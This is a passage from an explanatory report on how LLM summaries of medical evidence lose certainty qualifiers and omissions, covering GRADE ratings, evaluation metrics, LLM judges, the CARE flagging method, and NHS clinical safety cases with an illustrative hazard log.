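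The overall percentages also don't show whether the wrong ratings were too high or too low. In two studies that Altammami and colleagues review, LLMs gave guidelines higher quality scores than human appraisers did, which hints at leniency. But scoring guidelines is a different task from rating evidence, and the *EvidenceAgentBench* agents often rated the evidence too low when they couldn't see the Cochrane review. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, the grades that LLMs stated for isolated claims were no better than chance.

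### Copying a rating or generating one

If experts have already rated the evidence, an LLM only has to copy their rating accurately, without appraising the evidence afresh. It must first find the right review, a step that greatly improved the answers in *EvidenceAgentBench*. Software can then check that the quoted rating appears in the source, but the rating could still be misapplied. For example, the invented drug's guideline contains the word "moderate", which an LLM could attach to strokes instead of bleeds. A person or a second program therefore has to confirm that the rating belongs to the right outcome, comparison and population, and that no newer review has replaced it. A careful clinician with the source open could do this in a few minutes.

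Checking a new rating takes much more expertise. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists decisions that a human must specify or check, including the source of the estimate of untreated risk, the statistical model for pooling the results and the threshold for judging certainty. Guyatt, one of GRADE's creators, wants AI to justify all its key decisions so that a person can review them.

The choice of threshold alone can change a certainty rating. In the example where the invented drug has larger, better trials, the interval runs from 11 to 28 fewer strokes per 1,000. If the question is whether the drug prevents any strokes, the whole interval favours the drug and certainty stays high. But suppose patients would consider the drug worthwhile only if it prevented at least 15 strokes per 1,000. Part of the interval falls below that threshold, so reviewers could lower the certainty of a worthwhile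 benefit to moderate. A clinician who saw only "moderate" could not tell which threshold the software had used.

The GRADE Working Group is building a tool, GRADErater, around explicit rules for rating decisions. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRADE experts validated the rules and that the group is now evaluating a first version. The group plans to keep humans in charge of the ratings and to add generative AI functions later. A developer who uses an LLM to generate ratings should test it against expert ratings in the same medical field and report how many of its ratings were too generous and how many too strict.

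The strength of a recommendation is even harder to generate. Guyatt thinks the judgements it requires about values, costs and feasibility are well beyond current AI. GUIDE's draft recommendations agreed with NICE's in 92% of cases, but its designers leave the final decision to an expert panel. If no panel has made a recommendation, a summary should report that there is none.

The label should also show where a certainty rating came from. A clinician who sees "Low (rated by the review's authors)" knows to look in the review for the reasons. If the label is "Low (estimated by software; no expert rating found)", the clinician knows that nobody trained in GRADE may have examined the evidence.

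## How can a reviewer find what a summary left out?

Prompts and forms reduce the loss of qualifiers but don't eliminate it, so someone still has to check the finished summary. A reviewer can look up a doubtful claim, but can't tell from the summary alone what is missing. For example, "The drug may reduce strokes, from 100 to 80 per 1,000 patients" reads as a complete finding, and the reviewer has to read the source to learn that the certainty was low and that the drug also causes bleeds.

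To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the source, decide which parts matter, and check that the summary contains them. LLMs can do the reading and much of the checking cheaply. They are worse at deciding what matters, and clinicians often disagree about that.

### Why word-overlap scores miss a lost "may"

Researchers used to score most summaries by comparing them with a reference summary that a person had written. ROUGE, a widely used score, counts the words that the two texts share. If it ignores word endings, so that "reduce" matches "reduces", its simplest version is:

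ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the summary + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "The drug may reduce strokes in adults under 75 with an irregular heartbeat". A perfect match scores 1.

| Summary | Compared with the reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces strokes in adults under 75 with an irregular heartbeat | Too certain | 0.96 |
| The drug may increase strokes in adults under 75 with an irregular heartbeat | Opposite effect | 0.92 |
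| This medicine may prevent some strokes in adults under 75 whose heartbeat is irregular | Faithful | 0.59 |

Leaving out "may" lowers the score by only 0.04, and the one faithful summary gets the lowest score. BERTScore, a newer measure, compares numerical representations of words, so "medicine" can count as close to "drug". But one missing "may" in a 13-word sentence is still a small difference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies, groups BERTScore with ROUGE as a measure of similar wording rather than medical correctness.

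*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* tested such scores on 597 summaries by six systems from 2022. Each system had tried to write the conclusions of Cochrane reviews from the abstracts of the studies they included. Two annotators with biomedical training rated the claims in each summary and in the review's conclusion as strong, moderate, weak or "not enough evidence". The closer the summary's rating was to the conclusion's, the better the summary had preserved the strength of the claim.

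ROUGE and BERTScore were almost uncorrelated with this measure (−0.04 and −0.03) and with whether the summary gave the right direction of effect (0.01 and 0.04). They could also mislead a developer choosing between systems. The system with the highest ROUGE score was rated last by the annotators on both direction and strength, and the system they rated highest on both came fourth by ROUGE.

People's overall preferences were not a reliable guide either. When five raters chose which of two summaries better reflected the reference, the system that was worst on direction and strength came second overall.

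Some of the weak correlation may come from the ratings themselves, because the annotators agreed on the strength of the review authors' conclusions only 54% of the time. The study also suggested dropping the question about strength because the systems' rankings on strength and direction were so similar, but that would be a mistake for anyone who wants to catch lost qualifiers.

### What LLM judges changed

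An LLM judge can read the source directly, so it doesn't need a reference summary, and a developer can ask it specifically about certainty. Belem and colleagues used one to compare the certainty of two sentences, and Gumus used one to apply a rubric based on GRADE. In both cases, the judge mostly had a written claim to examine, and judges do much worse when the problem is an omission.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this on notes of medical consultations rather than summaries of research. They started with notes that contained the important facts from each consultation, then made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202. A judge from OpenAI's GPT family read the consultation transcript and assessed both the original note and the copy.

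Eight versions of the judge rated the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%, with ties counted as half.

A real reviewer has only one note, with no complete copy to compare it with. When given single notes, the version of the judge that had done best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Asking the judge to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. With that instruction, one version that answered yes or no flagged 40.3% of incomplete notes, up from 9.6%, but it also flagged 31.8% of complete notes, up from 8.9%. A judge from Google's Gemini family did better on single notes but still detected added or altered content far better than omissions.

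Fox and colleagues think the open question "Is anything missing?" gives a judge no text to check. They got better results by having LLMs list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One system that worked this way caught 24.6% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single long prompt with the same instructions caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions, especially when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

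People also miss most omissions. In an earlier study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients. But they caught factual errors at about the same rate, so unlike the judges, they were not especially weak at catching omissions.

Certainty ratings should be easier to check than most facts in a consultation, because a reviewer knows in advance that a GRADE review should rate each main outcome. The reviewer can therefore prepare specific questions, such as "Does the summary give the certainty of the evidence on strokes?" Unexpected qualifiers, such as a warning that the trials excluded people with kidney disease, are harder to write questions for in advance.

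### Whether LLMs and clinicians agree on what is missing

LLMs often disagree with clinicians when they have to decide for themselves what an answer lacks. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, had three LLMs judge whether chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions were complete. The models' AUROC ranged from 49% to 66%, where 50% is no better than guessing. Clinicians using the models' judgments would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

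When an LLM and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the LLM's was missing advice about when to seek help and about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both points could be valid, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the LLM was wrong. But frequent agreement that answers are incomplete can hide disagreement about what to add.

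LLMs can't reliably work out what a summary left out, but they do far better when clinicians list the facts to check for. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, asked senior physicians to name three facts that a summary of each patient's hospital stay must include. Ten LLMs then voted on whether each fact was present. For one set of 30 summaries, the LLMs' majority vote agreed with the majority vote of seven physicians more closely than a typical single physician did (kappa of 0.81 against 0.67). For another set, the LLMs and the single physician did about equally well.

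A reviewer can also build the list from what clinicians chose to include in past summaries. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to develop a small model that predicts which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would include in the summary. An LLM then checks whether a new summary covers the highest-ranked sentences. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary.

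Two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 LLM-written summaries. This method and one in which an LLM judged importance each supplied ten candidates per summary.

| Who confirmed the omission | Importance learned from past summaries | Importance judged by an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |

The clinicians disagreed with each other on half of the confirmed omissions that the learned method found, and on most of those that the LLM found. Lin and colleagues did not mix in any false candidates, so the study can't show how readily the clinicians agreed with whatever they saw. It also doesn't show how many omissions both methods missed.

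### How CARE flags possible omissions

A hospital can't use any of these methods to estimate how many omissions will get past the reviewer. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried to put a statistical limit on that number. Their method, Conformal Assessment for Risk Evaluation (CARE), adds flags to a finished summary in four steps.

1. **Label examples.** The developer gathers documents that already have a human-written reference summary, and an LLM writes a new summary of each. A stronger model, GPT-5 in this study, labels each sentence of the new summary as supported by the source or not. It also labels each source sentence as important or not, with the reference as a guide, and as covered by the new summary or not. An omission is a source sentence that is important but not covered.
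2. **Score the sentences.** A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates the same sentences for support, importance and coverage without seeing the reference. It rates each sentence five times on a scale of 1, 0.5 or 0, and CARE averages the ratings.
3. **Set the thresholds.** CARE compares the scores with GPT-5's labels and works out which scores should trigger a flag.
4. **Flag new summaries.** The clinician sees red flags on summary sentences that may lack support, and blue flags on source sentences that may be important omissions. CARE doesn't alter the summary.

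A source sentence gets a blue flag if its importance and non-coverage scores both reach their thresholds. Non-coverage is 1 minus the coverage score. In one calibration on research articles, CARE set the thresholds at 0.30 for importance and 0.10 for non-coverage. Suppose a review of the invented drug states that the evidence on strokes is of low certainty, and the summary omits this. If three of the sentence's five ratings are "relevant" (0.5) and two are "not relevant" (0), its importance is 0.30. Its non-coverage is 1, so it gets a flag. If only two of the five ratings were "relevant" and the rest "not relevant", its importance would be 0.20 and the clinician would see no flag.

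### How CARE sets its thresholds

CARE first needs a measure of failure, or loss, for each kind of flag.

Loss for unsupported sentences = 1 if any unsupported sentence has no flag, and 0 otherwise

Loss for omissions = omissions with no flag ÷ all omissions

If a summary has no omissions, its omission loss is 0. If CARE misses one of 20 omissions, the loss is 0.05, but if it misses a summary's only omission, the loss is 1.

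For red flags, CARE uses a method called conformal risk control. It chooses the threshold that produces the fewest flags while satisfying this rule, where n is the number of labelled documents:

n/(n + 1) × average loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

Suppose the target is 15% and k of the 350 documents contain an unsupported sentence with no flag. The left side of the rule is then (k + 1)/351, which is 14.8% if k is 51 and 15.1% if k is 52, so at most 51 documents may contain a missed sentence. The 1 is added because the next document, which nobody has checked, is treated as a failure. If that document comes from the same population as the other 350, its chance of containing a missed sentence is at most 15%.

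Blue flags depend on two thresholds, and CARE chooses from 21 values of each, or 441 pairs. The pair that looks best on the labelled documents might do so only by chance, so CARE uses a procedure called Learn-Then-Test to limit the risk of choosing such a pair.

CARE first orders the pairs without using any results, starting with those that flag the most sentences. It then tests each pair in turn against the hypothesis that its true average loss is above 15%. A pair passes if the p-value is 0.05 or less, and testing stops at the first failure. Of the pairs that passed, CARE uses the one that flags the fewest sentences.

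Because CARE tests the pairs in a fixed order, it can't approve any bad pair without first approving the earliest bad pair on the list. The test of that pair wrongly approves it at most 5% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, CARE leaves on average no more than 15% of the omissions in a document unflagged.

That confidence requires at least 19 labelled documents. With fewer, CARE flags the entire source. Even if CARE misses nothing in n labelled documents, the p-value can be no lower than 0.85 to the power of n, which is 0.054 for 18 documents and 0.046 for 19. Beyond 19, more labelled documents mainly reduce the reviewer's work. For research articles, CARE flagged 92% of source sentences with 25 labelled documents and 76% with 100.

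CARE has to set the two thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold alone and then added a fixed coverage threshold, the average share of missed omissions rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the dataset.

### How much the reviewer still has to read

The researchers tested CARE on five kinds of summary written by Llama 3.3 70B, with a target of 15% for both kinds of loss. Only the last row concerns research evidence.

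| What the LLM summarised | Summaries with a missed unsupported sentence | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations between doctors and patients | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Full sets of hospital notes | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
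| Biomedical research articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

CARE met the target every time. The simpler method, a standard cut-off of 0.5 for unsupported sentences, often missed it, and the loss exceeded 15% in five of seven tests. But CARE met the omission target for research articles by flagging 122 of the 169 sentences in an average article, so a reviewer would still have to read 72% of the source and wouldn't save much work.

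Part of the problem is deciding what counts as an omission. GPT-5 labelled 43.5% of the source sentences, or about 74 per article, as important but missing. The summaries had only about 13 sentences, so they could not have included them all, and most were probably details that a good summary should leave out. Prompts written specifically for research articles reduced the share of flagged sentences only to 65%.

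### What clinicians did with the flags

Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of summaries of consultations and hospital stays, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. They marked important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary. The table gives the share of omissions labelled by GPT-5 that each measure counted.

| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician marked the omission or CARE flagged it | 50.4% | 79.0% |
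| The clinician marked the omission | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Average time per review | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The increase from 50.4% to 79.0% counts every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rose by about ten percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The flags and the clinicians complemented each other, since the clinicians found 22.3% of the omissions without help from a flag.

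By GPT-5's labels, only 17.7% of the flags and 15.2% of the clinicians' own marks pointed to an omission. The flags may not have improved the final summaries either. When GPT-5 relabelled 70 of those summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. The three clinicians co-authored the study and used an earlier version of CARE.

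The clinicians took about eight seconds per source sentence. At that pace, reviewing the 122 flagged sentences in a typical research article would take 16 minutes, compared with about 22 minutes for the whole article. A doctor with two minutes to find an answer couldn't use CARE this way, but an editor might use it to check a summary once before thousands of clinicians read it.

### Where the guarantee stops

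CARE limits the average share of omissions it misses, so it can meet its target while performing much worse on some topics. For example, if half of a service's summaries concerned heart disease and half cancer, CARE could miss 5% of the omissions in the first group and 25% in the second and still meet a 15% target. Most summaries can also contain a missed omission even when the average is low. For research articles, CARE missed an average of 7.4% of omissions, but it missed at least one in 56% of the articles.

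The guarantee also assumes that future documents resemble the labelled ones. When the researchers set the red-flag threshold on short sets of hospital notes and used it on long ones, 17.5% of summaries contained an unsupported sentence that wasn't flagged. The blue-flag thresholds were more reliable, with the average loss staying within 15% in 19 of 20 tests on a different kind of document. When newer models replaced Llama as the summariser, CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of summary sentences, instead of about 14%, to meet the target for consultations and hospital stays. A developer who updates the model should therefore label new examples and set the thresholds again.

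CARE limits the omissions that GPT-5 labels, which may not be the ones that matter to clinicians. On summaries of hospital stays, GPT-5's omission labels matched clinicians' labels nearly as well as two clinicians' labels matched each other (F1 of 0.80 against 0.85). Both scores were lower for consultations (0.66 against 0.72). CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions in the consultation summaries by one clinician's labels, but 21.0%, well above the target, by the other's. These figures come from only 15 or 16 documents of each kind, and no clinician checked the labels for research articles.

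Certainty ratings could be lost at this stage because GPT-5 uses the reference summary to label source sentences as important or unimportant. Suppose the reference summary for the invented drug reports fewer strokes but not the low certainty of the evidence. GPT-5 may then label the source sentence about certainty as unimportant. If so, an LLM summary without the rating has no omission by CARE's definition, and CARE could report a perfect result for a thousand such summaries. The risk is realistic, since even Cochrane's plain-language summaries rarely mentioned GRADE when Jelicic Kadic and colleagues checked them. OmitEHR would have a similar problem if its developers trained it on past summaries that lacked ratings.

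The specialised prompts for research articles also do little to ensure that a summary keeps the certainty of the evidence. They list the study's aim, methods, main result and main conclusion as essential, but "granular numbers", which could include a confidence interval, as not relevant. They count a change in certainty as "partial" support, worth 0.5, rather than as unsupported. With a red-flag threshold of 0.50, as in one calibration with the general prompts, a sentence that changed "may reduce" to "reduces" would be flagged if all five ratings were "partial". A single "supported" rating would raise its score to 0.60 and remove the flag.

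A developer could fix much of this by deciding in advance what counts as important. For every source that uses GRADE, the developer could label each certainty rating, confidence interval, serious harm, limit on the population and recommendation strength as essential, regardless of what the reference contains. Bedi and colleagues note that developers can use clinicians' labels instead of GPT-5's, and that the method could give more weight to serious omissions. Nobody appears to have tried this with evidence summaries. The developer would need at least 19 labelled reviews, and preferably 50 to 100 to keep the number of flags down. For the ratings, a fixed list of questions about each main outcome might work just as well, and the reviewer would not have to read 122 sentences to find the missing one.

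## How is a safety case built for a medical summariser?

No prompt, form or automatic check keeps every qualifier in a summary, so someone has to decide whether a tool is safe enough despite the errors that get through. A safety case sets out the grounds for that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the tool is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nobody appears to have published one for an LLM that summarises research evidence, but a study of consultation notes covers most of the steps in building one.

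The nuclear industry used safety cases first, and the railways, the military and petrochemical firms later adopted them, according to *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*. A safety case usually rests on an argument about risk, so the developer has to show that they understood and dealt with each relevant risk. Under a compliance-based approach, a product instead counts as safe if it meets specific technical standards. A summariser could pass every standard test for invented citations and still leave out certainty ratings, which no test covered.

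Assurance is the work of producing and checking the evidence for a safety case. It has six steps.

1. **Define the intended use.** "Summarises Cochrane reviews and GRADE guidelines for hospital doctors" is specific enough to test. "Answers medical questions" is not.
2. **Identify hazards.** A hazard is anything about the tool that could lead to a patient being harmed, such as a summary with no certainty rating.
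3. **Rate each hazard** by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is.
4. **Add controls** that make the harm less likely or less severe.
5. **Judge the remaining risk** and decide whether the tool's benefits justify it.
6. **Monitor the tool after release,** and repeat the earlier steps when something changes.

The developer records the results in a hazard log, a table with an entry for each hazard.

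### Two standards for England

In England's National Health Service (NHS), the standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use it. Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to oversee the work. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025) that a manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each organisation must assess its own use of the product under DCB0160. A summariser that appears beside the prescribing screen in a busy emergency department carries different risks from the same software in a hospital library.

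Manufacturers can leave some controls for the hospital to put in place. Concentric, which sells software for recording patients' consent, gives hospitals a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* with a section for the controls in Concentric's hazard log that the hospital must put in place.

The standards' definition of health IT includes any product that provides electronic information for health and social care. Later NHS guidance narrows this to products that influence direct care in real time or close to it. A tool that doctors consult between patients would probably qualify, but one that helps an editor draft next year's guideline might not. Whether a summariser also counts as a medical device is a separate legal question.

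Both standards date from 2009, and their current versions from 2018. Official descriptions of their legal force differ. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required", but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, a weaker duty. Parliament has since changed the duty to "must comply" and allowed it to cover IT suppliers. Future versions of the standards are likely to use these powers.

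Those versions may not be published for some time. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and no revised standard appears to have followed yet. In focus groups before the consultation, manufacturers and health organisations identified AI governance as a gap and asked for stronger monitoring after release.

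Many organisations don't follow the existing standards. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 and learned of 14,747 deployments of digital products. Where organisations reported on assurance, only 17.3% of deployments had safety cases under both standards, and about 70% had neither. The presence or absence of a safety case doesn't prove whether a product is safe. Flashman (2026), in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, supports the standards but argues that in practice they have become a documentation exercise to satisfy procurement.

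### A worked example from consultation notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of risk assessment to LLM summaries. The summaries were notes of consultations between doctors and patients, not summaries of research evidence. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes.

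The researchers ran 18 experiments, each with 25 consultations, most of them mock primary care appointments. GPT-4 wrote the notes, and the researchers changed the prompt or the workflow between experiments. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors looked for hallucinations and omissions. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript did not support. Hallucinations were fabrications (43%), denials of a relevant fact (30%), mix-ups of unrelated topics (17%) or guesses about the cause of a condition (10%). An omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. Omissions concerned the current problem, the patient's history, or the explanation and plan. Either kind of error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

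| | Unsupported sentences | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) |
| Share that were major | 44% | 16.7% |
| Number of major errors | 84 | 286 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that unsupported sentences were more likely than omissions to be major errors. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for more than three-quarters of the major errors. A developer who fixed only the unsupported sentences would have left most of the major errors in place.

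The percentages in the table pool all 18 experiments, including set-ups the team rejected, so they aren't the error rate of any one tool. The effects of particular changes are more informative. Each row below compares two sets of 25 notes.

| Change | Major unsupported sentences | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and style rules, with "unknown" for missing information | 4 → 1 | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
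| Listing the facts in the transcript before writing the note | 4 → 25 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| Better instructions for filling in fixed fields | Not given (major and minor together: 4 → 3) | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

Listing the facts first made the notes much worse here, although in the work by Fox and colleagues a similar step helped LLMs to check notes. A developer therefore has to test each change, however reasonable it seems.

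The successes are less certain than they look. The prompts in the first row differ in their opening instructions, template and style rules, so it isn't clear which difference helped. The team also refined and scored its prompts on the same consultations, so they might produce more errors on new ones. Even if they didn't, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

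Asgari and colleagues rated the risk from errors using scales based on those for medical devices. Severity has five levels, from minor to catastrophic, and depends on the injury and on whether it affects one patient or several. Likelihood also has five levels, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). A grid combines the two into a risk score.

Their likelihood scale measures how often an error appears in the output, which can be very different from how often it harms someone. The scale is also coarse. "Medium" covers 10% to 60%, so a developer could cut an omission rate from 55% to 12% without changing the rating. For a more direct assessment of harm, physicians in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) compared two summaries of the same patient record and estimated the likelihood and severity of harm if a clinician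 used the worse one. A developer could have physicians compare an evidence summary with and without its certainty rating in the same way, although their estimates would still be opinions.

### A hazard-log entry for a missing certainty rating

The entry below is for an imaginary tool that summarises GRADE reviews and guidelines for hospital doctors. It uses the invented stroke drug as the example, and all the ratings and test results are illustrative. The severity and likelihood levels follow the scales that Asgari and colleagues used.

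| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary omits that the evidence is of low certainty. |
| Causes | The LLM drops the rating to save space, or the tool reads only an abstract that doesn't contain it. |
| Effect on the clinician | The clinician takes the benefit as established and offers the drug routinely instead of discussing the choice. |
| Possible harm | Patients who would have declined the drug take it, and some have a serious bleed. |
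| Initial risk | High. Severity: major (severe injury to several patients, with recovery expected). Likelihood: medium (90 of 300 test summaries had no rating). |
| Existing controls | The software rejects a blank certainty field and words the finding to match the rating. Each summary links to its source and tells the clinician to check it. |
| Test evidence | With the controls, 6 of 300 summaries had no rating. In all six, the field read "not rated in source" although the full source had a rating. |
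| Remaining risk | Medium. Severity: major. Likelihood: low (2%). Tolerable only if the developer can't practically reduce it further. |
| Owner | The manufacturer's clinical safety officer for the software and tests; the hospital's for training and local incident reports. |

The severity rating depends on how many people read the summary. A faulty consultation note usually affects one patient, but an evidence summary can influence the treatment of everyone whose doctor asks the same question. Basing the rating on a single serious bleed would therefore understate the possible harm.

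CARE, the method that flags possible omissions, is another possible control if an editor reviews summaries before release. Restricting the tool to trusted sources is less useful against this hazard. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has tested SmartGuideline, an LLM tool that answers from clinical guidelines, and its *AI Airlock pilot cohort* describes how such retrieval reduces the risk of invented content. But the agents in *EvidenceAgentBench* often overstated findings even after reading the right Cochrane review.

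### The argument and its weakest step

The safety argument that rests on this entry might run as follows.

1. Doctors use the tool only to find out what a published review or guideline contains.
2. In tests, 98% of summaries included the certainty rating.
3. A doctor who receives one of the other 2% will notice the gap by checking the source.
4. Very few patients will therefore receive a treatment they would have declined, and the benefit of quick access to evidence justifies that risk.

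The weakest claim in the safety case is that doctors will check the source, and it is also a very common one. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI tools that write clinical notes, found that the guidance treats clinicians' checks as the central safeguard, even though automation bias and unstable models undermine those checks.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians who draft documents with AI and found that they checked about 70% of the drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some may have sensibly concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong, but the survey could not distinguish this from complacency. These clinicians usually know the patient and can recognise what a note lacks. Most readers of an evidence summary haven't read the review, so they probably check less than 70% of the summary.

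A doctor who checks a summary may also still miss the problem. Fox and colleagues mention AI-drafted patient messages in which physicians missed most of the omissions. Experience may not protect against this either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced group fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

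Human review can work well in other conditions. According to *For the record*, a review of voice software for clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a wrong word is easier to see than a missing one. Review also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which is longer than doctors usually spend looking for an answer.

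A rough calculation shows how little this control might contribute. Suppose the tool writes a million summaries of the invented drug's evidence, each for a different patient's doctor, and 20,000 have no certainty rating. Suppose doctors check 70% of these and notice the omission in 30% of the ones they check, about the rate for omissions in the patient messages. They would catch 4,200 and miss the other 15,800. If the missing rating led doctors to treat 40 more of every 100 patients, which is close to the effect of recommendation strength in the German-language survey, another 6,320 people would take the drug and about 63 of them would have a serious bleed. If doctors checked none of the summaries, the number of additional serious bleeds would be 80.

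The drug would also prevent about 126 strokes among those 6,320 people if the best estimate is right, or cause about 44 if the true effect is at the unfavourable end of the interval. So leaving out the rating doesn't necessarily make patients worse off on average, but it denies them a choice that the guideline panel thought they should have, and it exposes them to bleeding for an unproven benefit.

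The division of work between DCB0129 and DCB0160 can hide this weakness. A manufacturer could list "clinician checks the source" as the hospital's control, and the hospital could add a line to its training slides, without either measuring whether doctors do it. The manufacturer could measure it by recording how often users open the source, and by giving doctors in a simulation some summaries with the rating removed. Until such tests have results, it would be safer to rate the remaining risk as if nobody checked and to work on reducing the 2%.

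### Separating summaries from appraisal

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fast information and slow evidence in the large language models era* that the fast processing of information should be kept separate from the slow work of validating evidence. They distinguish data (such as test results), information (data that has been organised and put in context), evidence (information that meets methodological standards) and practice. An LLM can retrieve and reorganise information in seconds, but in their view its output becomes evidence only after people have appraised it. A summary of a review doesn't count as evidence just because the review does, since the LLM may have changed the meaning.

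They set three conditions for a system that uses LLMs in this way:

- The LLM only retrieves, reorganises and presents existing information.
- People judge the quality of the studies and whether the results apply, and the system enforces this instead of merely recommending it.
- Auditors examine the whole system, including the human steps, and not just the LLM's output.

One example is screening for diabetic eye disease. An LLM could search for studies, extract the results and put them in a table. People would decide whether the studies were sound, whether the participants resembled the patient, and how to weigh the findings against what the patient wants.

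The LLM in the imaginary tool may therefore copy a certainty rating but not generate one. A doctor still has to judge whether the result applies to the patient, which is much easier if the summary describes who took part in the trials.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their article is a conceptual argument, and it doesn't test whether systems that meet the conditions are safer. They base the boundary partly on LLMs' limited agreement with Cochrane about risk of bias, and newer models may do better, as GPT-5 Pro did in the SAGE study. Wu and colleagues would still keep appraisal with people because they also see it as a matter of accountability. This reason doesn't depend on how accurate LLMs become, but it is a judgement about who should be responsible, not a finding about safety.

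### Monitoring after release

Tests before release can't cover every question that doctors will ask, so the manufacturer needs to keep sampling real answers. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen summaries and all of them include the certainty rating, the true omission rate is probably below 1%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, calls for at least two independent experts for each review, and the same rule would suit these checks.

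A random sample may contain few of the summaries that matter most. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 LLMs on 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology and found that dangerous errors were concentrated in a small subset of questions. A manufacturer should therefore also sample summaries of low-certainty findings separately, because a lost qualifier does the most damage there.

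The same study tested each LLM in six set-ups, such as with no source material, with evidence supplied, or with a search tool. On every measure of safety, the set-up explained more of the variation than the model family did. This supports auditing the whole system. A new search method or a rewritten prompt can matter as much as a new model, so any of these changes should trigger a full set of tests. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on safety analysis for medical devices, adds complaints and data from use after release to the reasons for updating the analysis.

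Summaries can also go out of date without any change to the software. If a new trial leads reviewers to raise the certainty for the invented drug from low to high, a stored summary that was faithful to the earlier rating becomes too cautious. The manufacturer should link each summary to the version of the source it used and check it again when a newer version appears. It should do the same for the test questions, or the tool will lose marks for giving the current rating.

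Incident reports are harder to collect, because a doctor who never saw the certainty rating has no reason to report its absence. Hospitals could ask staff to report any missing or wrong rating they notice, even if it didn't affect a patient. Flashman wants reports of digital safety incidents to go into the NHS's national system, Learning from Patient Safety Events, so that hospitals can learn about faults found elsewhere.

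The manufacturer also needs a record of who saw which summary. Oskrochi and colleagues describe an error in software for QRISK2, which calculates the risk of heart disease and stroke. Clinicians then had to review seven years' worth of patients with wrong scores. Those scores belonged to identifiable patients, but an evidence summary often leaves no trace in the patient's notes, so without a log nobody could work out whose treatment to review.

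## What do regulators and professional bodies require?

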